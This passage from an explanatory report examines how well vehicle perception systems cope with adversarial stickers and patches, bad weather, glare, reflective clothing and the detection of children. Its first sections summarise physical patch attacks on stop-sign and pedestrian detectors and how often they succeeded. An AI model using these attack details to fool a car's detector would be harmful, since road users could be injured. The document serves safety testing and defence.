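Both successful attacks hid a stop sign from Car 2 in all three runs. RP2 worked when made on Faster R-CNN and SIB when made on YOLOv5, but both failed when the surrogate models were swapped. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. The rates in those papers were also a poor guide to which attacks would work. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, but failed on every car, while RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, and was one of the two that succeeded.

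Three runs per combination give only a rough estimate of an attack's success rate. An attack with a true success rate of 37% would still succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 63% would fail three times in a row just as often. The researchers doubt that more runs would change the results, since each approach already gives the car several chances to detect the sign. They also stopped at three because testing one car took over two hours, and with ten times as many runs the sunlight would have changed too much for a fair comparison.

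The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure is too high because it counts every car sold by five brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four brands. The test also measured only what the dashboard displayed, not whether the car braked.

### What remembering a sign changes

The failures may have occurred because three of the four cars keep signs in memory. To test this, the researchers parked each car, held up a sign for one or three seconds, took it away and waited for up to a minute. Then they drove past the place where the sign had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved in every run as if the sign were still there, but Car 1 never did. The three cars appeared to store the sign's position until they had passed it, whereas an ordinary tracker typically drops a missing object within about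 three seconds.

With this kind of memory, hiding a sign is much harder. If the car detects the sign for a second at 40 metres, the stickers can work perfectly for the rest of the approach and still fail. Inventing a sign becomes easier for the same reason, because one false detection is enough. The researchers express this with two formulas. If f₁ to fₘ are the attack's chances of success at each of m moments when the car could store a sign, then:

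chance of hiding = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

chance of inventing = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

Here are the results for ten moments with the same chance of success at each:

| Success at each moment | Hiding a real sign | Inventing a false one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | Almost 100% |

This table simplifies the paper's metrics, in which the success rate varies with distance and the number of moments is calculated from the car's speed. Both the table and the paper's metrics treat the moments as independent, which is unrealistic because the same sticker is there in every frame. If a pattern with a 90% chance at each moment always succeeded or failed at all of them together, it would hide the sign throughout 90% of approaches rather than 35%. Two patterns hid the stop sign from Car 2 in all six runs even though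 that car remembers signs, so those patterns must have worked throughout each approach.

The number of moments, m, equals d ÷ (v × t), where d is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to store a sign. With a detection distance of 30 metres and a storage time of one second, the car gets about two chances to store the sign at 30 mph and about thirteen at 5 mph. A pattern with a 90% success rate at each moment would hide the sign 79% of the time at 30 mph but only 24% of the time at 5 mph. The slow approach in the road test therefore favoured the cars with memory, and some patterns that failed on the roof might work at normal speed. Motion blur could have the opposite effect, so only a faster test can show whether they would.

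The researchers also re-scored the three attacks with printed stop signs outdoors, this time on research models whose internals they could access. RP2 hid the sign in 57% of frames on average, but in 100% between 25 and 30 metres and only 10% between 5 and 10 metres. With memory included, RP2's estimated chance of hiding the sign from the car fell to 6.6%. SIB's rate fell from 87% to 45%, and FTE's from 48% to 5%.

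Memory had the opposite effect on attacks that create false signs. Averaged over frames, SIB's pattern for creating a false stop sign looked less effective than its pattern for hiding a real one. With memory included, the false sign had an estimated 64% chance of success against models not used to develop the attack, compared with 12% for hiding. The researchers didn't test false signs on the four cars, so this is still a prediction. If it is correct, printed patterns are more likely to cause false braking than a missed stop sign, at least in cars with this kind of memory.

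The choice of metric can reverse the conclusions drawn from older results. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to sample frames and take a majority vote, in which case an attack that succeeds in 84.8% of frames would be enough to fool it. But a car that stores earlier detections needs only one correct detection, which the remaining 15.2% of frames could easily provide.

But memory can't be the whole explanation. Car 1 had no memory of signs, yet all six attacks on it failed in every run, and the only car the attacks defeated did remember signs. A simpler possibility is that the patterns mostly failed to transfer because the cars' detectors differ too much from YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Maps are an unlikely explanation, since no map would show a temporary sign on a car-park roof. The test included only one car without memory, so it can't separate these causes.

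### Patterns on pedestrians and vehicles

The usual scores exaggerate how often patches hide pedestrians from a detector, according to Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*. A patch on someone's chest may make the detector draw three small boxes around parts of the person, or one box around the head and shoulders. If no box reaches the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, the person counts as missed, although a car would probably still brake.

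Cao and colleagues count an attack on a person as successful only if no predicted box overlaps that person at all. By this measure, their patch succeeded in up to 52% of images on detectors it had not been trained on and 54% on new datasets. An image counts as a success if even one person in it disappears, so a crowded street gives the attack more chances. But if a box around someone nearby overlaps the hidden person by a few pixels, the attack on that person counts as a failure. The figures are therefore not miss rates for individual pedestrians. The tests also used recorded images, so they did not measure whether a car would brake.

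Cao and colleagues also found that patches trained on small images, about 600 pixels across, work poorly on driving images of 1,200 pixels or more, where people take up a smaller part of the image. This is another reason to doubt that a high success rate on a standard photo collection will carry over to a car's camera.

Newer wearable patches attack several parts of the detector at once. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents one that lowers the confidence score, shifts the boxes and disrupts non-maximum suppression. The researchers argue that if an attack targets only one of these, the others can compensate. They report success against detectors in digital and physical tests, but these tests don't show how a vehicle would respond.

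In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tested a complete driving system, the end-to-end model SimLingo, though only in the CARLA simulator. They tried to make the car stop for a sign that wasn't there by hiding a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia and printing it on pedestrians' shirts. The pattern worked on a signpost or an unrealistically large pedestrian, but a normal shirt was too small. So they split the picture between two pedestrians, placed so that the halves lined up when seen from the car's camera. In principle, neither half would do much alone, and the pattern would work only when both people were in the right positions.

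The pedestrians either stood still or walked alongside the car, which had to be going slowly enough for them to keep up. Each setting had ten runs:

| Pedestrians | Stops caused by a false sign |
|---|---|
| One, with the full pattern, standing or walking | 0 |
| Two, with half the pattern each, standing | 0 |
| Two, with half the pattern each, walking | 5 |
| Two, with an unaltered camellia picture, walking | 3 |
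| Two, in plain shirts, walking | 1 |

Movement seems to matter because it keeps the pattern in view for longer. But the table is weak evidence that the hidden pattern itself makes the car stop. With ten runs each, a difference between five stops and three could easily be chance, and even the difference between five and one is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The halves also had some effect on their own. With two people walking and only one half of the pattern present, the car stopped in three runs for the left half and two for the right. SimLingo also reported stop signs more often, relative to pedestrians, with the ordinary flower than with the altered one. The stops may be mostly due to a large red shape staying in front of the camera near a junction.

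The test also produced some evidence of missed pedestrians, which are usually more dangerous than false stops. SimLingo reported pedestrians an average of 4.6 times per run when the two people walked in plain shirts, but only 1.6 times with the pattern. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues also describe an earlier CARLA attack in which a patterned pedestrian made a different driving model speed up and hit them. Conditions in that attack were unusually good for the pattern because the pedestrian stood still in the middle of the road, facing the car.

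A vehicle has much more room for a pattern than a shirt does. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, trained one patch on two detectors at once, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and then tested it on a third, SSD. On everyday photographs, SSD's average precision was 32 with the patch and 52 with a plain white patch. Covering part of an object makes the object harder to detect regardless of what is printed on the cover, so the white patch serves as a control and shows that about 20 points of the drop came from the pattern.

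Zhu and colleagues also placed the patch on the back and sides of trucks in CARLA, and photographed printed versions on real vehicles outdoors. They show example images from these tests but don't report success rates. They ran the detectors on individual images from different viewpoints, without a car driving towards the truck, so the tests don't show whether the attack works on a moving car at any speed.

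Full vehicle camouflage covers the whole body with the pattern so that it works from every side. A self-driving car that combines images from several cameras into one 3D estimate is harder to fool, because overlapping cameras may see the same truck from slightly different angles, and the pattern has to work in all their images at once. Zhu and colleagues tested only detectors that use one image at a time, so camouflage that hides a truck in a single image could still fail against such a car.

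### Twenty-eight failures and two successes

One argument that researchers have overstated the threat is that a complete driving system can tolerate some detection errors. Most of the published attacks failed on real cars, even in bright sunshine and with the sign directly ahead. Trackers cover brief gaps in detection, and many cars keep detected signs in memory. The simulated car in Wang and colleagues' study stopped even when the sign carried the strongest published pattern. Someone who wants to cause a crash at a junction also has simpler options that don't require a surrogate model, such as stealing the sign or covering it with a bin bag.

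An average over cars and attacks may understate the risk from someone planning to cause harm, who needs only one pattern that works reliably on a common model and can discard the failures. Two of the six patterns tried against Car 2's stop-sign function worked every time. If other cars of that model run the same software, the same printout should work on them too, and another copy costs almost nothing. A stickered sign may also go unreported, unlike a stolen one, because it still looks normal enough to human drivers. The attacks tested on the four cars dated from 2018 to 2022, so the carmakers could have read about them, and nobody had adapted the patterns to the cars' memory. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, patterns redesigned around braking distances were far more effective.

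The two sides are partly answering different questions. The 6.7% figure is a reasonable estimate of how often an existing pattern, picked at random, would hide a sign from one of these cars. The share of functions that at least one attack defeated, one in five, is a better measure of how safe each car is from someone who keeps trying, so it is more useful to a tester who has to vouch for a particular car. On present evidence, a driver is unlikely to meet such a pattern by accident, but a carmaker can't assume that its own model would resist one.

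### What a road test should record

A record of a road test should include the exact car, its software version and the function under test, because Car 2 failed on one type of sign but not the other. It should also include the surrogate model, the size and position of the pattern, the printing method, the light level and the speed. The test should cover the speeds at which cars normally approach the sign. If 30 mph is unsafe on a public road, testing on a closed track is better than limiting the speed to 5 mph.

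The tester should log each detection with its distance and time, because an average success rate over all frames doesn't show whether the failures were scattered or continuous, or whether the car detected the sign early enough to brake. For systems with memory, the log also has to show whether the system stored a single detection and for how long. Where possible, the tester should record the braking as well as the dashboard, since a car might display a sign without acting on it, or brake before displaying anything.

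Every pattern also needs controls tested under the same conditions, including the untouched sign or pedestrian, a plain patch of the same size and, if the pattern is part of a picture, the picture without the pattern. Without the picture-only control, the five stops in the camellia test would have looked like clear evidence for the hidden pattern. Testers should try both to hide real signs and to make the car detect signs that aren't there, and they should report every attempt and the number of runs. Ruling out an attack success rate above 10% with 95% confidence takes 29 independent failed runs in a row, so three failed runs can't show that a car is safe from the attack.

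## Testing darkness, weather, glare and clothing

Almost all cars encounter rain, darkness and low sun, but few will ever pass an adversarial patch. Engineers call a natural or accidental degradation of the input a corruption. Because corruptions aren't designed to do the most harm, they usually have to change an image far more than an attack would before the detector fails, but a corruption such as fog affects every car that drives into it.

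### How a corruption benchmark works

A corruption benchmark takes images in which the objects are already labelled, degrades copies of them by fixed recipes, and compares the detector's scores on the two sets. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, built an early one for camera detectors. They used 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and snow, at five severities each, which makes 75 degraded versions of every image. Developers may not train on these 15, because the aim is to measure how a detector copes with changes it hasn't met before. Two numbers summarise the result:

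score under corruption = average of the 75 scores

relative score = score under corruption ÷ score on clean images

On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, the detector Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 36.4 on clean images and 12.2 on corrupted ones. It therefore kept about a third (33.5%) of its performance, compared with half on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

A detector's relative score can rise even as its detection gets worse, so a tester should ask for the absolute scores on both clean and corrupted images. Michaelis and colleagues also repainted the COCO training images in the styles of random paintings, so that the detector would rely less on texture. Its relative score rose from 50% to 66%, but its score fell from 36.3 to 21.5 on clean images and from 18.2 to 14.1 on corrupted ones. Training on the original and repainted images together gave 34.6 on clean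 images and 20.4 on corrupted ones, an improvement under corruption for a small loss on clean images.

The size of a change to an image is also a poor predictor of how much it harms detection. Fog alters almost every pixel but leaves most local patterns intact. Impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, alters far fewer pixels but does much more harm. This is one reason a perturbation budget such as 8/255 has no useful equivalent for weather.

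### Newer results for lidar and fused detectors

Benchmarks for lidar and sensor fusion used the same method. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors*, applied 25 corruptions at six severities to 7,481 lidar scenes and tested eight detectors on the resulting set of more than 1.1 million examples. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) describes earlier tests of models that merge images from several cameras into one overhead view. Fog, snow, low light and motion blur all sharply reduced the models' accuracy, though the size of the drop varied between designs.

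*Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested detectors under six corruptions at severity 4 of 5. On cars in KITTI, a set of recorded drives, the detector SECOND had an average precision of 62.2 under corruption, which the paper's method raised to 67.1. On pedestrians in another dataset, ONCE, the detector PointRCNN scored only 4.2. A detector with that score is unfit to find pedestrians, but corruption may not be the cause, since a detector can score that badly in clear weather too.

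Detectors that combine cameras and lidar now keep most of their clean performance on standard benchmarks. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports that its detector scores 74.9 on clean nuScenes data and 68.5 on nuScenes-C, which adds 20 types of corruption, for a relative score of 91%. The gap between this and the 33% for Faster R-CNN does not show that the problem has nearly gone away, because the sensors, scenes, corruptions and scoring all differ. According to *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026), nuScenes accepts a detection if its centre lies within a set distance of the true one, from 0.5 to 4 metres. The Cityscapes score averages over overlap thresholds from an IoU of 0.5 to a very strict 0.95.

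Which sensors a test degrades also matters. In some of its tests, *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization* corrupts all six cameras and leaves the lidar clean, or does the reverse. This is a sensible way to simulate a dirty lens or a failing sensor, but snow affects the cameras and the lidar together. *MambaFusion* beat the older RoboFusion by 4.6 points on average but trailed it by 1.9 points in snow, its largest deficit.

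An average score can hide much larger differences between conditions. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) adds a repair step before the fusion stage of an existing detector. The best version raised the detector's average score under corruption by 3.4 points, but one version added 20 points in snow and 16 in fog. The original detector must therefore have been losing at least that much in both.

### Simulated weather and real weather

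A simulator can put fog into a clear photograph by calculating how much light from each object would survive the trip to the camera. For an object d metres away, the share is:

surviving light = e^(−β × d)

Here β measures the density of the fog. When β is 0.005 per metre, 78% of the light from a pedestrian 50 metres away reaches the camera, but only 37% does when β is 0.02. The simulator replaces the rest with grey. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) mentions other simulators that use physical models to add fog and snowfall to real lidar scans.

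Simulating fog keeps the street, the people and the traffic the same, so any change in the score comes from the fog. But a simulation includes only the effects its designer thought of. It may leave out other effects of real rain, such as drops on the lens, reflections on the road, and pedestrians carrying umbrellas and pulling up their hoods.

Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN on simulated fog and on real images from the driving dataset BDD100K. For the real images, they trained the detector only on clear weather or only on daytime scenes:

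| Condition | Score in clear or daytime images | Score in the condition | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real rain | 27.8 | 27.6 | 99% |
| Real snow | 27.8 | 23.6 | 85% |
| Real night | 30.0 | 21.5 | 72% |
| Simulated fog, β = 0.005 | 36.4 | 30.2 | 83% |
| Simulated fog, β = 0.01 | 36.4 | 25.1 | 69% |
| Simulated fog, β = 0.02 | 36.4 | 18.7 | 51% |

The 99% for rain is less reassuring than it seems because, as Michaelis and colleagues point out, many of the images labelled "rainy" show only a wet road. Real data is therefore not necessarily a harder test than simulated data, and a tester needs to know how heavy the rain was. Real images also differ in more than the weather, because the snowy and clear images show different streets. *MultiCorrupt* (2024), a benchmark for camera and lidar fusion, uses simulated corruptions partly because specialised bad-weather datasets cover few scenarios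 and look too different from standard ones.

The results of Michaelis and colleagues only weakly support their conclusion that robustness to simulated corruptions correlates with robustness to real ones. Training with the added repainted images recovered 42% of the points lost in the densest simulated fog, but only 14% of those lost in real snow and 12% of those lost at night. Performance improved in all three conditions, but a large gain in simulated fog poorly predicts the gain on a real road. Simulation is good for comparing software versions and finding weak spots, which then need checking in real weather.

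### Reflective clothing

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three small SUVs in the dark on a closed track for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American road-safety research group. The cars were a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. None of them drives itself, but each has automatic emergency braking, which brakes for a pedestrian if the driver doesn't. All three use forward-facing cameras, and two also have radar.

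An adult-sized dummy crossed in front of each car, from the near side or the far side, as the car approached at 40 km/h (25 mph). The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The lighting at the crossing was off, at 10 lux, or at 20 lux, which US federal guidance recommends. The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its runs, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2%. The table, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), gives the average reduction in speed with low-beam headlights. An average below 100% means that the car hit the dummy in at least one run.

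| Car and lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The Subaru stopped in time in every run except one, when the dummy wore the strips under 10 lux and the car slowed by 82%.

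The strips are meant to help human drivers, who quickly recognise the moving pattern as a person. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for black clothes with the strips at any light level, although at 20 lux the Mazda cut its speed by 84% for the same clothes without them. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have detected separate bright segments instead of a whole human shape, but they couldn't check because they didn't have access to the software.

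Each car made only about two runs per condition, so the Honda's 95% and 62% for white clothes may not reflect a real difference between the two light levels. The zeros for the strips are less likely to be due to chance, because they occurred at three light levels and in both walking directions. These results don't show that a road worker's outfit has the same effect, since real safety clothing usually has its strips on bright orange or yellow cloth. They also don't show how a robotaxi with more sensors would respond.

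The Honda had earned an "advanced" rating in IIHS's earlier night-time tests, in which the dummy always wore a black shirt and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that using a standard dummy may encourage carmakers to design for it. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* describes later tests by the motoring organisation AAA, in which cars with pedestrian braking avoided 60% of night-time impacts in 2025, up from none in 2019. High-visibility clothing still had mixed effects, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. Night tests therefore need several outfits, and child-sized dummies as well as adult ones.

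### Flashing lights at crash scenes

Emergency vehicles pose another difficulty because their lights keep changing. In August 2021, the US regulator NHTSA began investigating Teslas that had hit stopped emergency vehicles while using Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system. The investigation initially covered 11 crashes at scenes with warning lights, flares or cones, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. It led to a recall of about 2 million cars in December 2023 to address controls that did too little to prevent drivers from misusing Autopilot. The recall did not establish that flashing lights had blinded the cameras.

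On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed stretch of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD switched on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, or that the lights, flares or darkness had affected the car's cameras.

These crashes are a good reason to test flashing lights, though they are weak evidence about the cause. An ordinary corruption benchmark can't test them because it scores one image at a time. Suppose glare from a patrol car's lights pushes the detector's confidence below the threshold in two frames out of every five. The detector still finds the car in 60% of frames, but a tracker that needs four detections in a row never gets more than three, so it never reports the car to the planner. To test this properly, researchers can film a parked vehicle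 on the same approach with its lights off, steady and flashing at several rates, and check when the tracker picks it up.

### Tesla's software in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA is also investigating FSD in poor visibility. It opened the case in October 2024 after four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD on had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

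On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a deeper stage of investigation that Transport Topics says could provide the basis for a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then the agency had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and planned to examine six more that might be related. It identifies most of the crashes only by report number and gives a date only for the fatal one, which happened on 28 November 2023.

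FSD relies on cameras alone, and Tesla added software that is supposed to notice when they can't see well enough. The alleged defect is in this software, which NHTSA says fails to detect poor visibility and to warn the driver properly. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the software either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes, in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

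Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, and its own analysis suggested that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla also said in April 2025 that "direct photon counting", a new way of processing camera signals, eliminates the effect of glare.

NHTSA has not found that a defect exists. In July it sent Tesla a long list of questions, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the answers to 23 September. A timeline that Digital Trends published after the Fairfield crash lists no outcome. Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles can't be used as a crash rate, because Tesla's records had gaps that NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting, and the figures don't show how far those vehicles drove with FSD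 on or how far they drove in fog.

A detector that misses a car in dense fog is less dangerous if the system notices the fog early and slows down or alerts the driver. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla for the time from when the obstruction first comes into view to when the system recognises it, and from then to the alert and the handover. Any test in poor visibility should log these times as well as detection performance.

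### Average-case and worst-case robustness

A corruption benchmark measures something different from the adversarial searches in earlier tests. Average-case robustness is how well the detector does over the conditions it meets, weighted by how often it meets them. Worst-case robustness is how well it does in the most harmful condition within a stated set. An invented software update shows how the two can move in opposite directions:

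| Condition | Share of driving | Miss rate before | Miss rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 2% | 1% |
| Rain | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| Low sun | 1% | 20% | 40% |
| Average | | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| Worst | | 20% | 40% |

The update cuts the average miss rate by a third but doubles the worst one. Real detectors can show the same pattern. The method in *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception* improved scores under corruption for 11 of the 12 combinations of detector, object class and dataset. The exception was PointRCNN's pedestrian score on ONCE, which was already very low and fell from 4.2 to 3.9.

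The worst case over every allowed pixel change is a stricter test still, because the allowed changes include patterns that weather would practically never produce. Improving average performance may help in this worst case if it makes the detector rely less on fragile textures, but this isn't guaranteed. Michaelis and colleagues cite earlier work in which training an image classifier on one type of corruption did not improve its performance on others. If training on one natural change doesn't carry over to another, it is unlikely to protect against a pattern chosen specifically to make the detector fail. It is also doubtful that training a detector on faint pixel changes prepares it for fog, which that training doesn't include. A tester should run both kinds of test after each update and not infer one result from the other.

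### Choosing conditions and finding sudden drops

Testers should choose conditions based on where and when the car will drive. For a robotaxi service in a coastal city, the tester could take fog and rain from weather records, and use the sun's position to work out which streets face a low sun at rush hour. The tester could also survey the routes for unlit crossings, and for roadworks where people wear reflective strips. Some conditions need testing together, such as rain, darkness and a pedestrian in black.

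Rare conditions carry little weight in an average, but they are still worth testing. If dense fog makes up 0.5% of driving time, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day will spend 50 hours in it daily in total. NHTSA's questions to Tesla are a good model for what to measure. The agency asked for the greatest distances at which the system can detect an object and classify one in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. These distances are more useful than average precision because the tester can compare them with the car's stopping distance.

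Averages over severities can also conceal a sudden drop. Here are invented detection rates for a pedestrian 40 metres away in five densities of fog:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 83% | 75% | 67% | 58% | 51% | 66.8% |
| Detector B | 97% | 95% | 93% | 41% | 8% | 66.8% |

Detector B is much better in light fog but nearly useless in dense fog. The confidence threshold is a common cause of such a drop. Fog may lower a pedestrian's score gradually, from 0.36 to 0.32 to 0.28, but with a threshold of 0.3 the detector stops reporting her at the last step. Logging the scores as well as the detections shows how close she is to being missed.

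To find where detection drops, the tester first replaces the severity labels with physical units. If level 3 means a driver can see 200 metres and level 4 means 100, the next test is at 150. If the detector still works there, the next is at 125, and so on until the range is narrow enough to be useful. The tester should repeat this for different distances and types of clothing, because detection may drop while visibility is still much better if the person is wearing black. The car also needs to measure visibility as it drives, and to slow down or stop operating well before visibility falls to the point where detection drops.

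## Measuring how often children and partly hidden people are missed

Detectors also miss people in clear, unaltered images. Children need separate tests, and so do people partly hidden behind a car, a wall or another person. Most people in street images are adults in plain view, so the overall miss rate is a poor guide to how often detectors miss either group. A better detector could find people in both groups because they are at least partly visible, unlike someone completely hidden behind a van.

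### Twice as many children missed

The best-known figures come from a 2023 paper by Li, Chen and colleagues. *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* tested eight research detectors, four general-purpose and four built for pedestrians, on 8,311 street images. Two annotators judged by eye whether each person at least 50 pixels tall, with little or nothing in front of them, was a child or an adult. This produced 20,115 age labels.

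*Bias Behind the Wheel*, the latest version of the paper, published in a journal in 2025, reports that the detectors missed an average of 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults. The widely quoted "20.14% higher" is the difference in percentage points. In relative terms, the miss rate for children was 85% higher. The relative gap was much larger for some of the better detectors, such as Cascade R-CNN, which missed about 5% of adults but 27% of children.

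The age gap is similar in both versions, at 19.67 points in the first and 20.14 in the latest, but the skin-tone gap differs. The first version reported that detectors missed dark-skinned people 7.52 points more often than light-skinned people. Almost all of this came from two general-purpose detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which had gaps of about 30 points each. The other six averaged about a quarter of a point. In the latest version, the average gap is below one point at every level of image contrast, and at the middle level YOLOX misses dark-skinned people slightly less often than light-skinned people.

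The miss rates for children also changed between versions for all four general-purpose detectors but for none of the pedestrian detectors, so Li and colleagues probably re-ran or re-scored the general-purpose ones. The original skin-tone figure is no longer safe to quote, although it still appears in King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023). In the first version, the overall miss rates for women and men differed by only about one percentage point, but at night the rate was 3.5 points higher for women. The latest version gives this night-time gap more prominence.

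The first version also compares day and night:

| | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Day, average of eight detectors | 21.7% | 43.8% |
| Night, average of eight detectors | 41.9% | 68.5% |
| Day, Faster R-CNN | 6.0% | 26.7% |
| Night, Faster R-CNN | 10.0% | 40.9% |

On average, the gap between the miss rates for children and adults grew from 22 percentage points by day to 27 at night, but the ratio between them fell from 2.0 to 1.6 because the detectors also missed far more adults in the dark. The night figures are also imprecise, because only 591 of the 20,115 labels are for children and the published percentages imply that about 71 of those children appeared at night. If a single detector's measured rate is 41%, its true rate could easily be 30% or 52%.

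The evidence on rain is even weaker. Li and colleagues report that three of the four pedestrian detectors no longer showed a significant age gap in rain. But judging from the percentages, the rainy images included only about 20 children, too few to detect even a large gap reliably. PRNet's gap was slightly larger in rain than in dry weather, at 21.7 points compared with 20.4.

### Why detectors miss children

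Children are smaller, so they take up fewer pixels. The pixel height of a person depends on the camera and the distance:

pixel height = (focal length × person's height × image height in pixels) ÷ (distance × sensor height)

Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *Descriptor*, apply this formula to a thermal camera with a 14 mm lens, a sensor 8.16 mm high and an image 480 pixels high. At 50 metres, an adult 1.75 metres tall is 28.8 pixels high and a child one metre tall is 16.5. An adult 87.5 metres away would look as small as that child. With this camera, the child must be within about 16 metres to reach the 50-pixel minimum that Li and colleagues used. Li and colleagues' street cameras had higher resolution, but their figures still leave out the most distant children.

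Li and colleagues attribute the age gap mainly to size. They show that children tend to have small boxes and that the people whom detectors miss do too. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because children could also be harder to detect at any given size. A tester can check by sorting everyone by pixel height and comparing children with adults of the same height. These invented figures show two possible results:

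| Pixel height | Adults missed | Children missed if only size matters | Children missed if something else matters too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–80 | 35% | 35% | 50% |
| 80–150 | 15% | 15% | 28% |
| Over 150 | 5% | 5% | 12% |

If the results look like the third column, a sharper camera or a longer lens should remove most of the gap. If they look like the last column, the tester has to look for another cause. The gap can be dangerous in either case, because a child who matches an adult in pixel height is much closer to the car, which leaves less room to stop. The tester therefore also needs to compare children and adults at the same distance to judge the danger.

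Another possible cause is a shortage of children in the training data. Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, labelled more than 90,000 people in six driving datasets and found children "extremely underrepresented", along with wheelchair users. Li and colleagues re-ran their comparison with as few as a fifth of the adults, and the gap persisted. But this changed only the mix of people in the test images, so it can't show whether training on more children would help. A better experiment would be to train the same detector twice, once with several thousand extra children and once with the same number of extra adults, then compare the two versions on people of equal pixel height.

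In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019), the 24 best of 33 detection methods all missed children more often than adults, by an average of seven percentage points. Brandão suggested that posture may be partly responsible, because children run, play and bend down more. The test used only about 40 children, none of them in driving scenes, and most of the methods are now obsolete.

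The 2025 study by Khoshkdahan and colleagues casts some doubt on the idea that movement makes people harder to detect. The researchers sorted pedestrians by posture, using the marked positions of 17 body joints. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the eight detectors' miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people standing with straight legs close together than for people with bent or spread legs. It was 4.9 points higher for people with straight elbows than for people with a bent elbow. A walking person's legs may form a more distinctive outline than a single vertical shape. The gaps barely changed when the researchers tested only people taller than 110 pixels, so size doesn't explain them.

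This doesn't settle the question for children, because the data had no age labels. A crouching child would also be grouped under "bent or spread" with thousands of walking adults, who are probably much easier to detect. Crouching and sitting therefore need separate tests. Side views, which are typical of someone crossing the road, also need separate tests. The detectors missed people seen from the side 3.0 points more often than people facing the car, and 6.3 points more often than people facing away.

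### What happens when something hides the legs

Occlusion can't explain much of the age gap that Li and colleagues found, since they excluded people who were more than slightly occluded. On a real street, occlusion probably widens the gap. A wall half a metre high, directly in front of a person, hides half of a one-metre child but only 29% of a 1.75-metre adult. The usual benchmark includes only people who are at least 65% visible, so it would include the adult and leave out the child.

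Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured how much the miss rate rises when each joint is out of sight. At the 0.25 threshold, the average increase was 21.1 points for the hips, knees and ankles, 12.2 for the shoulders, elbows and wrists, and 4.7 for the eyes, ears and nose. These figures can't be added together, because when an ankle is hidden, the knee usually is too. The figure for the head may be too low, because a nose counts as hidden when someone faces away from the car, and the detectors found people facing away more easily than others.

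The effect also depends heavily on the detector. Hiding the left knee raised the miss rate by 33.6 percentage points for the general-purpose YOLOv12-S but by only 6.6 for Cascade R-CNN. Extra training on pedestrian images cut the increase for YOLOv12-S to 20.4 points, but its overall miss rate at that threshold rose from 19.8% to 22.9%.

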